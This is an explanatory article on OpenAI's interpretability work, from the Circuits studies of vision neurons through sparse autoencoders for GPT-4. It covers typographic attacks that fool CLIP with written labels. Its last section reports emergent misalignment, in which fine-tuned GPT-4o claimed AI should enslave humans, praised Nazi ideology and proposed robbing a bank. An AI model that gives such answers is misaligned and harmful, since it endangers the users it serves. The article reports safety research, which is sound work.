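# OpenAI's interpretability research, from Circuits to sparse autoencoders and persona features

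## Neurons and circuits in vision models, 2018 to 2021

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In 2018, a group of researchers at OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, began studying the internal parts of networks one at a time. Nobody writes the rules a network follows. The engineers who build an image classifier choose its general layout, feed it many labelled pictures, and let an automatic procedure adjust millions of numbers until the network labels most pictures correctly. Anyone can inspect those numbers, but it isn't clear from looking at them how the network works. The OpenAI group wanted to know whether a person could learn to read them anyway, roughly as a programmer reads code without comments.

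A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of neurons. A neuron, in this sense, is a unit that produces one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. It multiplies each incoming activation $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and in the networks discussed here turns any negative total into zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

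Training adjusts the weights. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons. A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation.

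Chris Olah, formerly of Google Brain, made the first attempts in 2018 to explain individual neurons through their weights. At OpenAI he led the small Clarity team. Gabriel Goh extended the work, Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a less obvious family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the software.

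In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared an unexplained network to source code with question marks in place of the variable definitions. The weights between neurons mean nothing until a reader knows what each neuron stands for. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Olah hoped for a sort of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but a person could understand it and it would be faithful to the network. The team was not interested in readable approximations, and when a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Goh proposed testing whether the readable version could work as a drop-in replacement for the original, with no effect on final accuracy.

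The team was far from meeting that demanding standard. Most of its work concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google with around 10,000 neurons. In the talk, Olah said that about 3,000 of them were well understood, that coverage of the early layers was about 80%, and that no one yet understood any non-trivial network.

### Three claims and ten neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the team's programme in March 2020 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had founded. It made three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They labelled all three speculative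 and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Distill then published a series of follow-up articles, the Circuits thread, each on one circuit or one small family of neurons. The main example was a family of ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team chose curves as a middle case between edge detectors, which everybody agreed image networks contain, and neurons for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted.

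Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what makes the neurons fire:

- *Feature visualization*: an optimizer adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal, and the result is reliably a curve.
- *Dataset examples*: the photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
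- *Synthetic examples*: artificial curves of a chosen radius and angle excite the neurons, and straight lines or sharp corners do so much less.
- *Joint tuning*: as the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron falls silent and the next in the family begins to fire, through the full 360 degrees.

The other three concern the neurons' connections. The weights leading into the neurons form a plausible method for detecting curves, the neurons that use their output respond to things that contain curves (circles, spirals, three-dimensional shapes), and a person who understands the method can write the weights by hand and get a working curve detector.

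Many of the photographs that most excite one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, and somebody looking only at photographs might well have called it a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested it in several other ways. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Strong activations matched curves closely. Weak activations, which are by far the most common, matched them less consistently. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, with some justification, since a visualization of what had excited the neuron in the "unrelated" images often revealed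 faint curves that Cammarata had missed when his eyes were tired after hundreds of pictures. Still, 55% is a much weaker match to curves than the images of the strongest activations suggest. The synthetic tests also showed that the detectors were fragile, since barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights

The circuit evidence matters more for whether a network is readable. InceptionV1 applies the same calculation at every position in an image, and a curve detector in layer 3b takes an earlier neuron's activations as input over a five-by-five patch of positions. So 25 weights link the two neurons, and they can be viewed as a small picture.

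Olah and colleagues drew that picture for an early, cruder curve detector and a later, better one with the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around the arc are close to zero or slightly negative. A short curve running in the right direction at any point along the arc therefore counts as evidence for the larger curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they count as evidence against it. For a later detector with a different preferred angle, the whole pattern rotates to match. The 25 numbers are a slight simplification, because InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the steps together, ignoring that negative values are set to zero in between. They also did not understand the role of many smaller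 weights.

The strongest test was to build the curve circuit from scratch. Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers. Edge detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed small-curve detectors, and both lines and small curves feed the final curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial curve neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves, and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah reported in his weekly Alignment Newsletter that the circuit takes around 50,000 parameters, and that Olah set them without looking at the original network. This was feasible because the ten curve detectors are near-copies of one another at different angles, as are many of the neurons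 beneath them. By Shah's account, this symmetry cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Unlike the original, the artificial circuit did not cope with changes of colour and texture, so it falls short of Goh's drop-in replacement even for this small piece of the network.

Later researchers confirmed that the curve neurons exist but questioned whether the neuron is the right unit for describing them. The ten detectors leave gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found additional detectors that fill those gaps by using sparse autoencoders, a tool OpenAI also applied to language models. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and Gorton's extra detectors as parts of a single continuous representation of angle, which a small group of directions captures in full.

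A second circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers and detects dogs, which InceptionV1 has to recognize well because its training data include about a hundred breeds. One chain of neurons responds to dog heads facing left, and a mirror-image chain responds to heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other at each step. At the end, neurons that take input from both respond to a dog's head facing either way. *Zoom In* describes it as somewhat surprising that training produced separate cases and then merged them. The expected result was a cruder detector for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, which could have been enough for the network to get by.

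### Neurons with several meanings

In the same essay, Olah and colleagues described the biggest obstacle to the programme, which was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. They called these neurons *polysemantic*. Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team considered whether it was detecting some shared visual element, such as a likeness between headlights and eyes. They ruled this out because feature visualization produced a cat's face with whiskers and, separately, shiny car bodywork.

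Neurons with several meanings are a problem because the method depends on giving each neuron a name. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them covers 25 possible pairings. Researchers can see the weight's value but cannot tell from it which of those pairings it is there for.

A car circuit suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. The layer called 4c has a clean car detector, with positive weights from wheels in the lower part of its input window and from car windows in the upper part. The next layer has no such detector, and the car feature is instead spread over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. They explained that a layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact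 right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and features along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere only slightly. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can separate the two, and the network saves neurons for other uses.

This was a conjecture drawn from one circuit. The paper suggested that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into pure features or train networks that do not mix features. OpenAI researchers later tried both approaches, and in 2026 Cammarata returned to the problem of neurons that mix features.

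### Objections

Some critics doubted that there was much to find in image networks. They argued that these networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that neurons that look meaningful matter less than those that do not. Others doubted that very deep networks would split into recognisable parts, because each layer makes only a small adjustment to the output of the one before. Some in the interpretability community also worried that the work was too qualitative to count as science.

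Olah and colleagues answered the last worry in two ways. They pointed out that the discovery of cells under the microscope was also a qualitative result, and it changed biology. Their better reply was that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah gave an example in the talk. When the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The account of the dog circuit therefore passed a real test. As Olah and colleagues partly concede in the essay, this does little to settle the doubt about whole networks, since a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about how a model behaves. They thought that with enough effort, claims about a model's behavior would break down into claims about circuits.

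Researchers disagreed about how much effort the method required. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months on them. Cammarata and colleagues still maintained that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post after the first Circuits articles came out, wrote that the method involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand and that he did not expect it to scale.

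The Circuits researchers made no strong case for universality. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. They rightly called this evidence anecdotal. Establishing the claim would require showing that the same features form in many networks and that the same weights connect them. Five years later, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) described a case of this kind in a very different architecture, a vision transformer that builds curve detectors out of line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does. Curves are among the most generic visual features, though, so this example is little evidence that more specific features, such as dog-head detectors, are universal.

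### Microscope

Most outsiders had no practical way to check claims like these. Visualizing a whole network could take hundreds of GPU hours, and several versions of InceptionV1 existed, so it was not always clear which neuron a paper meant. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. Each neuron had its own address, so if a researcher proposed that neuron 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237, anybody could look up all three in seconds. Schubert, Petrov and Carter were the main contributors to Microscope.

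### CLIP and the Spider-Man neuron

The team's last large study of vision was *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021). It examined the image side of CLIP, a newer kind of model that OpenAI had announced at the start of that year. CLIP has one side that processes images and another that processes text, and training pushes matching pictures and captions from the internet towards similar representations.

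In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described human neurons that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Petrov and Goh found neurons in CLIP that they compared to these. One fires for photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". The nearest equivalent in InceptionV1, a general detector of human faces, does not respond significantly to drawings or text.

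Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons of CLIP's final image layers into families, including neurons for regions of the world, particular people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, fictional universes, colours and times of year. A few others respond to the number of objects in a picture. In a sample of 50 neurons from these layers, they judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. They judged another 18% polysemantic and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because they made these judgments themselves, the 76% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

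"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examined a few neurons in more detail, including one for Donald Trump. OpenAI's researchers labelled about 650 images that activated this neuron to different degrees. At the highest activations (more than 30 standard deviations above zero), over 90% of the images had to do with Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence. The paper concluded that these neurons are more like topics than detectors of a single object.

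CLIP has fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, so it represents some emotions as combinations of neurons. Its representation of "bored", for example, is roughly a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one. OpenAI also reported offensive associations, such as a Middle East neuron linked to terrorism and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Because the same neurons respond to objects and to words, Goh and colleagues suspected that writing on an object might override its appearance. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. To measure how often such "typographic attacks" work, they added a word at eight fixed spots on each of 1,000 test photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without the added text, the model had classified 74.2% of images correctly.

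| Word added | Class the attack aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

In one example, the model's top guess for a photograph of a chihuahua was correct, with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, it gave pizza 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%. The team had found the trash, meow and dollar-sign attacks by looking for neurons that respond to particular words. This was a modest success for the method, because reading the neurons led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. A brute-force search through class names found other attacks, including "shark", without looking inside the model.

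How serious this mistake is depends on which answers the model is offered. Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that the apple test made the model pick one class name from a fixed list, so it could not answer "an apple with a label that reads iPod". A week later he reported demonstrations that better-worded options greatly reduced the errors. Text in an image still strongly affects CLIP's answers. In an experiment by Stanislav Fort that Shah summarised, adding the correct label as text to each picture in a standard test set raised the model's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

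Goh told Fortune (2021) that the findings were perhaps evidence that neural networks "are not as incomprehensible as we might think". But OpenAI also reported that it had found no San Francisco neuron in CLIP, nor any neat combination of "California" and "city", even though the model could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The researchers thought the information lay in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated shape.

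The Clarity team was breaking up by the time the CLIP article appeared on March 4, 2021. Goh, Cammarata and Petrov still gave OpenAI as their affiliation, as did two newer collaborators, Chelsea Voss and CLIP's developer Alec Radford. Carter had moved to the software company Observable, and the author list includes no employer for Schubert or Olah. Olah and other former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic that year.

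## Explaining GPT-2's neurons and decomposing GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

Cammarata and his colleagues had spent months studying ten curve detectors. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, too many to study that way. In May 2023, a new interpretability group at OpenAI used another language model, GPT-4, to explain what each neuron does. Cammarata had the idea, and William Saunders worked out how to score the explanations. The group published the results for all the neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023).

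### One neuron in three steps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for every token. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, uses neuron 131 in the fifth layer of GPT-2 as its worked example.

To explain a neuron, the researchers first ran a large body of text through the model and picked out the passages where the neuron fired most strongly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which later repeated part of the work, reports that the researchers used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and showed GPT-4 the top five. GPT-4 received them as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and wrote a short explanation. It explained neuron 131 as responding to citations.

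GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token in new excerpts. For a neuron that fires on citations, for example, it should predict high activations for "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)" and almost none for ordinary prose.

Finally, the researchers compared the predicted activations $s$ with the real ones $a$. The explanation score is the correlation between them:

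$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted activations rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's real ones, and a score near 0 means that the explanation doesn't help predict them. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding score, described in *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) notes for a university course. The team replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 ran, and measured how much less this disturbed the model's output than fixing the neuron at its average. This took far more computation, so they mostly used the correlation score.

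Most of the explanations were poor. In its post of the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and said that most of these were "not very interesting". Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* and reported an average score of 0.15. Lee and colleagues got about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons, using a weaker model for the predictions. Some neurons were more interesting, such as one that fires on "had" when the sentence is about how things could have been different.

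The low scores were due at least partly to the neurons rather than to GPT-4, since many neurons may have no short description. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but according to Pichat and colleagues, theirs scored low too. Lee and colleagues tried several simpler ways of presenting the excerpts. The best gave the plain text followed by a list of the tokens where the neuron fired strongly. It raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 did.

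Scores also fell sharply as the model being explained got larger, though more capable explainers wrote somewhat better explanations. Within GPT-2 XL, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. OpenAI eventually wanted to check its largest models for safety problems, and the method could be expected to do worst on those.

### What a high score leaves out

Leo Gao, another member of the team, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score, even though it is too broad. The team had noticed in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations tended to have this problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used the neuron to show why the score needed replacing.

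Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out why the score misses such errors. It rests on only ten excerpts, five where the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If a fraction $p$ of all text excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

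$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, that is half a percent. The explanation will nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, then tested 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the explanation covers, and searched a large body of text for other things that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of what its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of what made the neuron fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday. Among these 300, higher scores did not go with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

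This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the excerpts with the strongest activations. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also matched their description much less well when they fired weakly. The results from the other half of the study are harder to excuse. Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect what GPT-2 does with the concept in the explanation. In their example, they run the model on a prompt like "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it had when the prompt was about the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

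They ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping whole groups of neurons. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the right tokens had a much larger effect. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

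### From neurons to directions

The 2023 paper already contained a hint of what to do next. Gao ran an experiment in layer 10 that dropped the neurons and looked for directions in the layer's activations that GPT-4 could explain well. He started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the directions he found, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure optimizes the very score it reports, so the gap flatters the directions. Still, it fitted the idea of superposition, in which features are spread over many neurons, and it pointed to directions as the better unit. (A 2026 claim that most neurons are readable after all has reopened the question.)

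A large model has too many directions to search for one at a time. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds many at once, without labels or explanations. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a small number of these directions. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had already applied SAEs to small language models. At OpenAI, Gao worked on the method with Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu. They were in the interpretability group of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until they both left OpenAI, shortly before the SAE paper came out in June 2024.

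### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE takes its input from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer such as GPT-4 passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it. Call this vector $x$. The encoder turns it into $n$ numbers, one for each latent, and $n$ is much larger than the length of $x$. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, to produce an approximation $\hat{x}$:

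$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the $b$ terms are constants that the SAE learns, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. With so many latents, the SAE could rebuild $x$ well by using a great many of them at once, which would explain nothing. Something has to keep most of them at zero. In the older design, training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activation, the $L_1$ penalty:

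$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents. The $L_1$ penalty instead limits the total size of their activations, which is easier to optimize but shrinks every nonzero activation, even when the latent's direction is exactly right. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and an input lies 3 units along it. An activation of 3 would reconstruct the input exactly, but the loss for an activation $z$ is $(3-z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the activation is 2.5.

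Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and limited the number directly, using a rule that other researchers had introduced in 2013. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

Training then only has to minimize the reconstruction error. Here is a toy SAE with five latents for three-number activations, with $k = 2$ and $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$. Each latent's encoder and decoder vectors point in the same direction. The input is $x = (4,\ 0.3,\ 2)$.

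| Latent | Direction | Value from the encoder | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.44 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −2.16 | 0 |

The decoder adds 4 times the first direction to 2 times the third and gets $\hat{x} = (4,\ 0,\ 2)$. The squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If latent 1 usually fires on French text and latent 3 on legal language, a person can read this activation as French and legal, losing only the 0.3. Researchers have to check afterwards whether the latents of a real SAE have such clear meanings, because the training doesn't require it.

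TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the older design for the same number of active latents, and the advantage grew with the size of the SAE. One drawback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is.

### Dead latents

The larger an SAE is, the more of its latents stop firing altogether during training. A latent that never makes it into the top $k$ doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction error doesn't adjust it, and it stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when no steps were taken to prevent it. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

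They used two remedies. They initialized each latent to read along the direction it writes, as in the toy example. They also added a second, lightly weighted loss for dead latents, meaning those that had not fired in the last 10 million tokens. This loss trains the most promising dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of $x$ that the active latents missed. It adds about 10% to the training compute. In the team's largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

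### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

That SAE had 16 million latents. The team trained it on GPT-4's activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, over 40 billion tokens. Some of its latents were more abstract than anything in GPT-2. The team describes latents that fire on the same concept in several languages, and others that fire on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. One latent in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) fires on phrases about people and things being flawed.

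How many latents would be enough? Gao and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error. In their units, 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. With 32 active latents per token, the formula reduces to roughly

$$L(n) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163}$$

| Latents | Error predicted by the formula |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 |
| about 1 million | 0.36 |
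| about 16 million | 0.30 |
| about 1 billion | 0.25 |
| no limit | 0.20 |

An SAE with 128 times as many latents reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Reducing it to 0.25 takes another 64 times as many, or about 16 million latents. That last value is an extrapolation, because the team could not train its largest SAE until it stopped improving. An error of 0.20 remains at any size. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, and suggested that some of the activation may be noise or may have structure that an SAE can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. OpenAI said that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

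### Measuring quality

A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the latents mean anything. An SAE with enough latents could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly, but a person would learn nothing from it. So Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures of quality.

One test is whether the SAE has found features that a researcher would expect. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that did best at each. The latents did better than the individual numbers in the residual stream. This test takes little compute, but it relies on people knowing in advance which features are natural.

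Another is whether a simple explanation fits a latent in both directions, covering what makes it fire and leaving out what doesn't. This was the lesson of "don't stop". Using GPT-4 to check for overly broad explanations would have been extremely expensive, so the team fell back on a program that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns with gaps. It is a crude tool that can't express anything like "hypothetical". (Costs have since come down. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 by earlier methods would cost about $200,000, and by its own method $1,300.)

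The third measure is how widely the effects spread when researchers switch off one latent. If the model computes with separable concepts, removing one should change its predictions for only a few words. In GPT-2 small, the effective share of predictions affected was 10% to 14% for a latent, compared with 60% for a single number in the residual stream.

These three measures generally improved with more latents. The choice of $k$, the number of active latents per token, was a compromise. A higher $k$ helped with the classification tasks and the separability of effects but made the latents harder to explain.

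The remaining measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when researchers replace its residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction. Earlier papers reported this as a percentage, where 0% is the performance of a model with that layer's activations set to zero and 100% is that of the intact model. The 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues put the figure in a footnote and explained why it means little. Setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the loss were 12 for the zeroed model and 2 for the intact one (invented numbers), a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18. That gap matters because most of the expense of training goes into reducing the loss by the last few tenths.

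They therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had taken. The SAE misses whatever accounts for the difference between GPT-4 and a model trained with a tenth of the computing, which may well include the abilities that matter most for safety. This figure is a much better guide than the other to how complete the decomposition is.

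Gao and colleagues also wrote that a large share of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. The SAE was trained only on GPT-4's activations from 64-token passages, which may be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour. An SAE also describes only one point in the model. OpenAI noted that it does not show how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it, the questions the Circuits work had set out to answer.

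### Are they useful?

OpenAI hoped that in the short term the features would help with monitoring and steering models. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. Gao and colleagues had a small success with this when they found a latent for profanity in GPT-2 and forced it to negative values, which made the model swear much less. They didn't compare this with simpler ways of reducing profanity.

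When other researchers made such comparisons in 2025, SAEs mostly did worse than other methods. For detection, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, a single direction in the raw activations fitted to separate labelled examples, such as prompts with and without harmful intent. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary ones at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), tested conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as very few or badly labelled examples, and found no consistent advantage. For steering, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked best, and that SAEs were not competitive with other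 methods.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply in its title. An SAE can find things that nobody thought to test for because, unlike a probe, it doesn't need someone to decide what to look for and supply labels. This argument seems right, and OpenAI's 2025 work on misaligned models used SAEs for this kind of search. But accepting it means giving up a good part of what OpenAI had hoped for in 2024, because monitoring a model for a known danger would then be done with a probe.

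Searching with an SAE also depends on its latents being sound units, and there is some evidence against that. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs for smaller, openly available models. They suspected that average scores obscured a problem, because a few latents account for much of the activation. In a typical SAE, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of it. For each latent they sampled, one language model wrote an explanation, and another used it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent would fire. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The order was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of the activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others.

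That gap is too small to support much alarm about SAEs in general. It was about five points in SAEs with OpenAI's TopK design, though, and two of the seven designs had no significant gap. The same dominant latents were also more likely to share much of their direction with another latent. In one TopK SAE, Zhang and Wang found a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two hardly ever fire together, and a person would label them differently, but their directions are only about 42 degrees apart, while unrelated directions would be close to 90. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

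## Persona features behind emergent misalignment, 2025

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, from the research group Truthful AI and elsewhere, reported a side effect of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) that they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's answer contains a security hole and doesn't mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations to commit crimes. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), put the rate of such answers at 20% on a selected set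 of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

Training on insecure code isn't enough on its own to cause emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, the resulting model did not become malicious in the same way. They suspected that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters more than the content. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model, which could test an idea like this.

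### Bad advice in eight other fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025, revised October 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues began by showing that emergent misalignment isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, the user gets nosebleeds in the sauna, and the subtly wrong answer recommends taking aspirin beforehand, even though aspirin thins the blood.

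The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these answers and asked each copy 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. Merely wanting more power doesn't count, and the team replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Models trained on correct answers scored zero. Models trained on wrong answers in maths, science, health or car maintenance scored between 56% and 71%, compared with 20% for insecure code. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that when a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

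Safety training made little difference here. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the standard version.

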